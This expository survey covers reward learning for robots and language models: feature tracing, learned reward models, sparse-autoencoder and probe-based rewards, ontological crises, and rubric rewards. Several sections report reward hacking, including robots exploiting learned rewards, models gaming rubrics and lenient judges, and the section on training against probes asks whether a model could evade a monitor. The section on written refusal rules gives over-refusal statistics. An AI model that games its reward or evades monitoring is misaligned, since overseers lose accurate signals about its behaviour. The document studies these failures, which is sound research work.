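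In one simulated task, an arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL led to success in about 70% of trials, roughly the same as training on the true reward. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings reached about 10%. With 25 rankings, RAPL reached about 45%. In a harder version, the arm had to push rectangular blocks together and ignore cubes, and the blocks' colours were irrelevant. RAPL succeeded in about 65% of trials, and the alternatives again reached no more than about 10%.

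RAPL also computed its reward from ten expert demonstrations, which the ordinary reward model did not have. But the demonstrations alone don't explain RAPL's success, because several other methods used the same demonstrations and matching technique with standard vision networks and did no better than the reward model.

A simulated person with access to the true reward provided all of those rankings. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used rankings from real people for three tasks on a physical robot arm. The arm had already learned each task from 100 demonstrations, but often did it in a way the user disliked, such as touching the inside of a cup. For each task, the user ranked videos 20 times. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to generate 200 more to retrain the arm. The table gives the share of 15 test situations in which the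 user approved of the arm's behaviour.

| Task | Before retraining | Reward model, 20 rankings | Reward model, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork gently in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Pick up a bag of chips by its edge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials, so the cup and chips results are best read as matching the hand-labelled rankings. The saving in human effort is more convincing, because collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. RAPL did less well on the fork, where the user cared about both the grip and the height of the drop.

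### Editing the feature list in words

If the owner already knows that the laptop is the problem, the quickest way to teach the robot may be to tell it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to choose the features and demonstrations to set their weights. When the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can make three kinds of edit:

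- Add: if no existing feature covers the complaint, it names a new one and writes code to compute it, such as distance from the laptop.
- Generalise: it looks for the intention behind the complaint and broadens the feature to match, for example from laptops to all electronics.
- Mask: it removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns weights for the edited list from demonstrations, using the same noisy model of the demonstrator as before.

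The researchers tested this method, called FLEX, on seven small navigation problems that called for different combinations of edits. FLEX's average reward ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, where 1 is the best possible. A method that could only add features ranged from 0.59 to 1.00, and one that started with an exhaustive list and removed features ranged from 0.43 to 1.00. Asking the same language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave average rewards from 0.64 to 0.99. The experiments used GPT-4o, and much stronger models now exist, so breaking the edit into steps may help less now.

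The test problems were designed around these three kinds of error, which favors a method that can fix all three. A more demanding test used sequences of five corrections on a simulated arm, with the objects on the table changing between stages. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well. The other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features or failed to broaden earlier ones.

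In one study, 12 people typed their own corrections and rated FLEX higher than the method that only added features, both on task performance (p = 0.035) and on understanding their intentions (p = 0.006). They watched the arm in simulation, partly because some of the other methods made it move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations from a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

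Generalising depends on the language model's inference about why someone complained. Most people who want coffee kept away from a laptop probably want it kept away from a phone too, but an owner with a waterproof phone might prefer the shorter route. The paper acknowledges that the method is less suited to personal or unusual preferences. FLEX also doesn't use language to learn feature weights. "Stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't require a new feature, and FLEX learns how much further the arm should go from the demonstrations alone.

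### What the teacher has to know

Feature tracing assumes that someone who corrects a robot knows what they are correcting. That assumption is reasonable for a person who has just pushed a cup away from her laptop. But the participants in the 2022 study taught features that the researchers had described to them, and most of those features were spatial and easy to see. The participants in the FLEX study saw the desired path next to the robot's current one. Neither study tested whether people could discover for themselves that a feature was missing.

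A person may also know what is missing but be unable to demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature too abstract to trace. Someone might feel uneasy when a robot arm moves near them without knowing whether its speed, distance or direction of approach is the cause. They can't begin a feature trace until they work out how to make the discomfort stronger or weaker.

Even a feature that is easy to demonstrate can be ambiguous. If the laptop stays in one place during all the traces, the network could learn distance from that part of the table instead of distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues tested a laptop feature at a position absent from training and collected 40 traces for it, twice as many as for the ordinary laptop feature. This was possible only because the network's input included the laptop's position.

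Most of the evidence comes from robot arms moving a few objects on a table, where the important features are distances, angles and ways of gripping. Homes contain many more objects, and a person may care about several features that no one has listed. Rankings are the easiest form of teaching when people can't name what is wrong, but what they can teach still depends on which videos the robot shows. If the arm goes around the laptop in every video, the owner's rankings can't teach it that passing over the laptop is bad.

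## What goes wrong when the reward rests on a learned representation?

When people rank videos to train a robot, the network learns its own features from the rankings, so nobody has to name them. Developers of language models often learn reward functions in a similar way. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

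The reward model usually starts out as a language model. Its developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. If φ(x, y) is the list of activations (the network's internal numbers) after it has processed prompt x and answer y, the reward is

r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y)

This reward has the same form as the cup robot's, but training sets the features as well as the weights, and the features have no names. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 such features.

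To fit the reward model, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Training minimises the average of −log P over all the comparisons, with y₁ as the answer the person chose. Taking the derivative with respect to w gives the update after a single comparison:

new w = old w + α(1 − P)(φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))

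where α sets the size of the step. Any feature that is higher in the chosen answer gains weight, whatever the reason for the difference.

Suppose a reward model has only two features, correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words. In every training comparison, the chosen answer is correct and 100 words longer than the rejected one, which is wrong. The difference in features is always (1, 1), so their weights stay equal during training if both start at zero. Once both weights reach 1, a correct answer of 100 words scores 2 and a wrong answer of 300 words scores 3. Length is a spurious feature because it goes with high reward in the training data but isn't what people value. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem, since the model ranks them all correctly.

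A reader could find this flaw by looking at two named weights, but can't tell from 4,096 unnamed ones whether the reward depends on length or has any feature for laptops. However, the linear formula restricts the reward less than it did with hand-written features, because the network can compute a product such as f·l before the last layer.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The researchers used each task's known true reward to label pairs of trajectories, and trained reward networks on 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

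| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots had learned to score well on the reward they were trained on. In the feeding task, the network's reward gave an average return of 277 for the robot trained on it and only 124 for the far more successful robot.

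In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions was as informative as the distance between them. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The network had correctly learned that a folded arm was worse than a successful reach, but it also rewarded the speed of one joint, which spinning made very large.

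Joint speeds have no direct effect on the true reward for reaching. Removing more of these irrelevant inputs improved the robot's performance, but choosing which ones to remove required knowing the true reward. Accuracy on new comparisons did not reliably predict the robot's behaviour. Some networks with over 99% accuracy still produced robots that performed badly, and in some cases accuracy rose while behaviour got worse. The labels came from the true reward, so human inconsistency can't explain the main results.

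Recent reward models for robots have similar faults. *CriticHack* (2026) examined 20,992 attempts at a task scored by Robometer, a learned reward that works from images. The average score was 0.651 for successes, 0.137 for most kinds of failure, and 0.701 for failures involving the wrong object. A success outscored a wrong-object failure only 37% of the time, so a cup robot with a reward like Robometer might learn to deliver the wrong cup. Across all failures, successes scored higher 81% of the time, because most failures were of other kinds. Multiplying Robometer's score by that of a separate verifier raised the figure for wrong-object failures from 37% to 83%.

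### Length, confidence and agreement

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for language models, including the top scorer on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. To measure the effect of length, they collected a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordy correct answer (477 words) to each of a set of school maths problems. If length has no effect, a reward model should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

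All five models were sensitive to length, but in different directions. An older model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer when it was the wordy one. Several newer models instead gave wordy answers lower scores. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues found that such efforts can overcorrect, so that a concise wrong answer scores higher than a wordy correct one.

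Every model also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" added. Adding these words to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model against such a reward encourages it to sound certain whether or not it is right. The five models also showed sycophancy (a preference for answers that agree with the user), favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, and were influenced by the order of the options.

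Fein and colleagues' correction works on the activations. They average the activations for answers that have some property, subtract the average for answers that lack it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p. They then remove that direction from the activations, h, of every answer before computing its reward:

h_new = h − (p·h)p

In the two-feature example, the direction for length, p, is (0, 1). Removing it turns the long wrong answer from (0, 3) into (0, 0) and the short correct one from (1, 1) into (1, 0), so the correct answer scores higher. This depends on finding p by comparing answers that differ only in length. If the long answers had also been the correct ones, p would point equally along both features, and removing it would give every answer a score of 0. The researchers avoided this by comparing wordy and concise versions of correct answers.

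The correction reduced the biases involving length, hedging and position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It was much less effective for sycophancy and writing style, which a single direction in the representation doesn't capture.

Even a successful correction for one spurious feature can lead a language model to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that reward models depend on several spurious features that are correlated with one another, and that each carries some information about quality. If a correction reduces the reward for length, a language model can still raise its score through the other features. The paper identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes.

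It is also hard to know which biases to correct. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts for five style features, including the number of characters and the number of line breaks. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests its correction partly on 1,000 human comparisons in which a preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers conflicts with what people chose. Both target biases that researchers already suspected, and a list of suspected biases can be incomplete, just as a hand-written list of features can.

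### Reward models with readable features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to turn unnamed activations into features that people can recognise. It takes a list of activations, x, and produces a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero:

z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Vz + b

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to 0. Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the offset b to make the reconstruction, x̂, as close to x as possible. Because so few entries can be nonzero at once, each one tends to specialise, and researchers hope it will correspond to a single concept.

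Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model on these features. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, using about 50 million sequences of ordinary text. They then discarded the later layers and trained a reward of the form

r = Σ wᵢzᵢ

on human comparisons, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the 8-billion-parameter version there are 65,536 features, but at most 192 of them are active for any answer. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature after seeing texts that activated it.

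| Feature | Weight | A text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | A chemistry calculation with a final answer in a box |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | Advice never to request sensitive information by email |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 | A joke in which a bartender calls his customers sausages |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | Instructions for deleting evidence of hacking |

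A developer can break any reward down into its active features and change a weight that looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while other rewards barely changed. Under the formula, changing a feature's weight wᵢ can't affect the reward for an answer where its activation zᵢ is 0, so the small change in other rewards shows that the feature was seldom active where it shouldn't have been.

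Making the features readable did not reduce accuracy. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.5 for the best conventional reward model in the comparison. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. However, two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

The feature names are less reliable than the reward formula. The "ethical considerations" feature also responds to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A language model trained on this reward might therefore get a higher reward by ending every answer with a polite offer of help. The "offensive" feature responds to advice about living frugally under an alias, which is suspicious but not rude. GPT-4o based each description on a few texts, and many concepts could fit those texts, just as "over the laptop"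 and "over electronics" mean the same thing when the laptop is the only device on the table.

Showing that a feature affects behaviour doesn't show that its label is correct. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) amplified features inside a robot policy and found two that made the robot lift a bowl higher. The paper's ranking method had selected one of them for a task, but the other came from a random sample. A higher lift is therefore weak evidence that the method had found a feature specifically about lifting.

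Adjusting weights also can't restore a distinction that the representation has lost. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses predictors trained with someone's preferences built in. Under certain conditions, this training pushes the outputs for different cases closer together, and in the extreme it aliases them, so that different cases get the same output. Gans therefore favours learning about the world first and applying preferences later, except when people would struggle to use the more detailed output. Zhang and colleagues partly follow this order, because their autoencoder is trained on general text before any comparisons are used. If an owner later starts to care about laptops, the autoencoder may already have a laptop feature that can be given a weight.

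### Using a model's own features as the reward

Features can also serve directly as the reward. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (February 2026) describes using them to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. Checking each claim with a web search would be too slow and expensive during training. But earlier research had found that a model's activations often carry information about whether a claim is false, even when the model makes the claim anyway.

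Goodfire started with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and had it answer prompts that called for many facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, labelled the claims as true or false and judged attempts to fix the false ones. These labels trained several probes, small classifiers that take Gemma's activations as input. The probes are used in sequence:

1. One probe finds the pieces of text that make a factual claim.
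2. Another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. When that probability is high, Gemma writes either a correction, which replaces the claim, or a retraction, which admits that it may be wrong.
4. One of two further probes grades the result, depending on whether it is a correction or a retraction.

The reward is the grade from step 4 multiplied by two scores from the original Gemma, one for readability and one for staying on topic. Without these two scores, the model could earn a high reward by writing gibberish that happened to score well on the probe. Training also held the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40, because admitting a mistake is easier than fixing it and the model might otherwise have made only retractions. Grading with probes cost about 90 times less than grading with Gemini.

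After about 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 new prompts. Goodfire divides this reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text lead to fewer false claims later on | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with individual claims | 13 |

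Only the first part changes how the model ordinarily writes. The other two need the probes to keep running after training, and the 58% figure also depends on generating 32 candidate fixes each time and using the probes to pick one. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and its corrections placed in the text, already achieved a reduction of about 31%, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the 58%.

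The probes detected only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

A model could reduce its hallucinations by saying less, so the researchers counted its claims. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, or 59.1 when corrections were placed in the text, compared with 63.6 for the original. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, which suggests that their general quality had not changed. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by a point or less, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Goodfire describes these results as showing no degradation. That is reasonable overall but slightly generous, given the MMLU drop and the method's aim of improving factual accuracy. Repeated or severe corrections occasionally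 made the text break down.

These checks share a weakness, because Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. If Gemini consistently mistakes some kind of false claim for a true one, the probes will learn the mistake and the evaluation won't reveal it. The researchers audited samples by hand to reduce this risk.

### Does training against a probe ruin it?

Many safety researchers object to using probes as rewards. A probe is useful for monitoring because the model has not been trained against it. If training rewards the model for satisfying the probe, the model could keep making things up while its activations change so that the probe no longer detects it. The probe would then be unreliable as both a reward and a monitor.

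Goodfire runs the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma so that the model in training can't raise its reward by changing its activations without changing the text. The model writes the text, the frozen copy processes it, and the probes take the copy's activations as input. The reward also reaches the model as a plain number, so training can't backpropagate through the probe to find which activations would raise it.

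After training, the researchers ran the same probes on the model's own activations. The probes worked about as well as on the frozen copy, so the monitor was still usable. Goodfire concludes that the model could change its behaviour much more easily than its representations.

This deals with hidden activations, but the model can still cheat by finding false corrections that the frozen copy represents as good ones, just as it can find long-winded answers that a conventional reward model overrates. There was no sign of this within 360 training steps, since Gemini's grades improved as training went on. The researchers accept that longer training might change the result.

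Optimising internal features has already gone wrong in a small robotics test. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* applied a sparse autoencoder to Octo, a model that controls robots. Some of the autoencoder's features tracked the task and the robot's current phase, and were associated with success in a small pilot. The researchers then built a reward from these features. At each stage of a simulated task, they generated several short sequences of actions and had the robot carry out the one with the highest reward.

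The method found actions with much higher feature rewards than random choices, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials. Choosing actions at random, or by the values of random features, also led to one success in four. Octo succeeded in all four trials when left alone, and in three of four with the researchers' own way of sampling its actions. Because the researchers had picked starting conditions in which Octo always succeeded, the feature reward could not have improved on its success rate. Four trials are too few for precise conclusions, but the result is a clear example of a feature that accompanies success without producing it. Octo's features may have indicated that a trial was going well in the situations Octo normally creates, and the selected actions took the robot out of those situations.

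Goodfire trained its probes on examples of good and bad corrections, while the robot's features came from an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations. That may explain some of the difference, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*SAEPO* (2026) gives autoencoder features a smaller role. A language model answers each question several times, and a verifier marks each answer right or wrong. SAEPO then uses features from the right and wrong attempts to help determine which words in an answer get more of the credit. The features don't change the verifier's reward, and they have no effect when all the attempts are right or all are wrong. A misleading feature can still distort training by misplacing credit, but the verifier still determines which answers count as correct.

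### When the features change and the weights don't

A set of weights has meaning only for a particular set of features. With a weight of −1 on each of path length, height and steps above the laptop, the cup robot's straight route had a return of −7.0 and its detour had a return of −3.2. Suppose a vision network computes the laptop feature and keeps training after the owner has set the weights. That training need not preserve the feature's sign, so the network could still represent the laptop perfectly well but count the four steps above it as −4. The straight route's return would then rise to 1.0 while the detour's stayed at −3.2, so the arm would carry coffee over the laptop.

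Simple changes like this have an exact repair. If the new features are φ′ = Aφ, where A is an invertible matrix, the owner's reward is unchanged under the weights

w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

because w′·φ′ = w·(A⁻¹Aφ) = w·φ. An engineer can estimate A by running the old and new networks on the same images.

Freezing the network that computes the features, as Goodfire did by using a frozen copy, keeps the features from changing meaning during training. Zhang and colleagues froze their autoencoder but kept training the layers that feed it, so a feature's meaning could still have changed. They had GPT-4o describe the features only after this training had finished. If the whole network is frozen, however, the reward can't use anything the agent later learns about what kinds of things exist.

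If the new model of the world divides things up differently, there may be no matrix A. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. In his example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom, leaving its goal without a definite meaning.

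A goal defined entirely in terms of the agent's sensor readings would still apply after the agent's model changes, because the readings stay the same. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about the world outside the agent, and an agent that values only its readings has a reason to tamper with them.

His own method translates the goal. Let g be a rule that takes a state in the new model and gives a probability for each state in the old one, and let g′ be a rule for going the other way. An agent can predict the result of an action in the new model directly. It can also translate its state into the old model with g, predict the result there, and translate back with g′. A good pair of rules makes the two predictions agree:

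T_new ≈ g′·T_old·g

where T is the table of probabilities for moving between states when the agent takes a given action. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), and searches for the g and g′ with the smallest total. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

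U_new(s′) = Σₛ g(s | s′)·U_old(s)

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at either end, and wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best result from ten runs of the search was:

| Location in the new model | Corresponding location in the old model |
|---|---|
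| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probabilities of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated goal gives location 5 a value of 1 and every other location 0, so the agent goes to the right end, as expected.

A goal in the middle of the corridor is harder to translate. Suppose the programmers had wanted the agent to stand at old location 3. The same table gives new location 4 a value of 1 and new location 3 a value of about 0.5, so the agent stands at new location 4. That is right if the programmers wanted it one step from the right end, but if they wanted it two steps from the left end, it should stand at new location 3. Both descriptions picked out the same place in the old model, and de Blanc's method chooses between them using only the structure of the corridor, with no information about why the programmers wanted the agent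 there.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. To apply it to a modern neural network, an engineer would first have to identify the states of the network's world model.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

De Blanc's agent has access to both models, but when a machine tries to learn what a person values, one of the models is in the person's head. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that this makes it hard even to say what the machine should learn.

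People's values concern things they infer but don't directly observe, which statisticians call latent variables. The cup's owner sees light reflected from her laptop, but she cares about the laptop itself, including the parts she can't see. She also cares about its real condition, not her estimate of it. If the arm spills coffee into the keyboard and wipes the surface clean, she may believe the laptop is fine, but she hasn't got what she wanted. To help her, the arm has to find whatever in the world, or in its own model, corresponds to "the laptop" in her model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, which includes working out what "corresponds" means.

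Sometimes a person's values depend on a concept that corresponds to nothing in the world. In Wentworth's example, a person wants ghosts to actually be happy, rather than just wanting to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, a machine has nothing to improve. Trees are an easier case because a very different mind would probably also notice that they form a repeating pattern, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. A person's values can depend on both kinds of concept, and the person may not know which is which.

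Learning from comparisons has the same problem. Suppose a person ranks possible worlds using pictures supplied by a machine. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In another world, the news has shown mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The machine could infer that people dislike news coverage of genocide. News coverage would then be a spurious feature, like length, but careful labelling wouldn't remove it because the person can't tell the world with the hidden genocide from the peaceful one either.

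If people ranked the machine's possible actions instead of pictures, they would have to predict what those actions lead to. Some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a medieval farmer's. People's behavior doesn't reveal everything they value either, because someone can care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

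If a machine plans with a person's model of the world, that model's errors lead it to make bad predictions. If it plans with its own, more accurate model, that model may not define the things the person values.

In the first reply to the post, a commenter argues that no general rule for matching models can solve this, because the right match also depends on the person's preferences. People have often discovered that something they valued didn't exist, or wasn't what they had thought, and have worked out what to value instead. The commenter suggests that a machine should learn which of these revisions people would endorse on reflection. Nobody has turned this suggestion into an algorithm that works for realistic models. In de Blanc's corridor, it would mean asking the programmers whether location 3 mattered because it was two steps from the left end or one step from the right.

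## Do criteria written in plain language solve the problem?

A reward model trained on comparisons has thousands of features without names. Developers who want a reward that people can read can instead write down what a good answer should do. They call such a list of criteria, each with a weight, a rubric. A second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted sum of its verdicts becomes the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write this as

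r(x, y) = Σ wᵢcᵢ(x, y) / Σ wᵢ

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with different rubrics. If the only criterion is that a program passes its tests, this is the test-based reward for coding agents.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do after spilling coffee on a laptop, and the rubric has four criteria:

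| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to switch off and unplug the laptop | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends having a technician check it | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how liquid damages electronics | 2 | No | Yes |
| Is kind | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **1.0** |

The long answer also suggests turning the laptop back on after an hour to see if it still works, which could destroy it. No criterion mentions this, so the bad advice doesn't lower the answer's score. A fifth criterion against turning on a wet laptop, with a weight of 5, would raise the short answer's score to 0.8 and lower the long one's to 0.67. But the rubric's author would have to anticipate that mistake to include the criterion.

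### The judge as a feature map

A rubric reward is a linear reward, w·φ, whose features are the judge's verdicts. The criterion "is accurate" takes two words, and the judge's parameters determine which statements count as accurate. Under the chain rule for description length, the rubric's author writes only the short part, K(r | F*), and the judge supplies the features, F. Rubrics are practical because nobody has to define "laptop" or "technician" when the judge already has those concepts.

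The reward also depends on which judge applies the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared several judges with the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models, using the same rubrics and the same answers to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of verdicts, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9%. When Qwen disagreed with the panel, it was nearly always more lenient. In 37.1% of its verdicts, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected.

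### Rules for refusing

OpenAI researchers used an early version of this method to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into propositions such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". For each proposition, a judge estimated the probability that it was true of an answer. The total reward was

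R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R_helpful came from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness, and most of the features φᵢ were these probabilities. There were about 20 features for each type of response. The researchers fitted the weights to ranked synthetic answers, and labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the judge's instructions.

They compared the result with a model trained only to be helpful and with one that also learned from human safety ratings. Team members evaluated the answers without knowing which model had written them:

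| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Did not refuse safe requests | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The model trained with rules scored higher than the one trained on human ratings because it refused far fewer safe requests, although it was less safe. Its lead over the helpful-only model is small, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 on the two F1 scores.

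In Mu and colleagues' first attempt with human ratings, the model refused every safe request in the evaluation because the ratings included too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers discovered the problem only after training. With written rules, an unnecessary refusal lowers the reward directly, whatever the balance of examples.

The largest judge's average accuracy across the propositions was 93.6%. It was least accurate, at 82.9%, when judging whether an answer was "complete and accurate", the proposition closest to overall quality. Mu and colleagues expected rules to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

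### Rubrics for open-ended questions

Gunjal and colleagues applied rubrics to questions in medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. Stronger language models wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, averaging 7.5 criteria and usually based on a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and a model with 7 billion parameters trained on the resulting reward.

The best version achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10. The GPQA result is more independent evidence, because HealthBench, like the reward, scores answers with a rubric. In this version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so it determined how much each criterion counted as well as whether an answer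 met it.

An experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts gives a better idea of where the gains come from:

| Basis for the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

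Giving the judge a reference answer achieved about two thirds of the total improvement without any rubric. The rubric added another 4.2 points.

Later comparisons also found modest gains. *ARES* (2026) reports average scores of 52.69 with a rubric for each question, 51.79 with one general rubric, and 49.53 with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a small model on a standard rubric reward raised its average on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, while training it to imitate good answers raised the average to 45.0. Human checks are rarer, though *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) included a blinded human comparison of 30 pairs of research reports, which its researchers describe as only a directional check on their automatic results.

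### Higher scores, worse answers

A rubric score can rise because answers improve, because the judge makes mistakes, or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the last two causes. It measures the judge's mistakes as the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied that three stronger models all rejected. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

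The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion, gave credit for something the answer never stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix was nearly the same for both.

The better judge did not solve the problem of omissions. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

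In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or for avoiding something. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is correlational. *Autorubric* (2026) found a related pattern in a smaller experiment, where scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and some factual criteria remained unmet.

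*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum. It scores medical answers on coverage, measured by the type of criteria used in training, and on appropriateness, measured by physicians' criteria held out from training. Training a 4-billion-parameter model raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

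The researchers could see the incentive to name items without analysing them before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Adding a mention of a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

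In the laptop example, an answer that leaves out switching off the laptop but meets the other three criteria scores 0.6, only 0.1 less than the short answer. The paper's remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the first two criteria form one group and the last two another, the answer that leaves out switching off drops to 0.3, while the short answer stays at 0.7.

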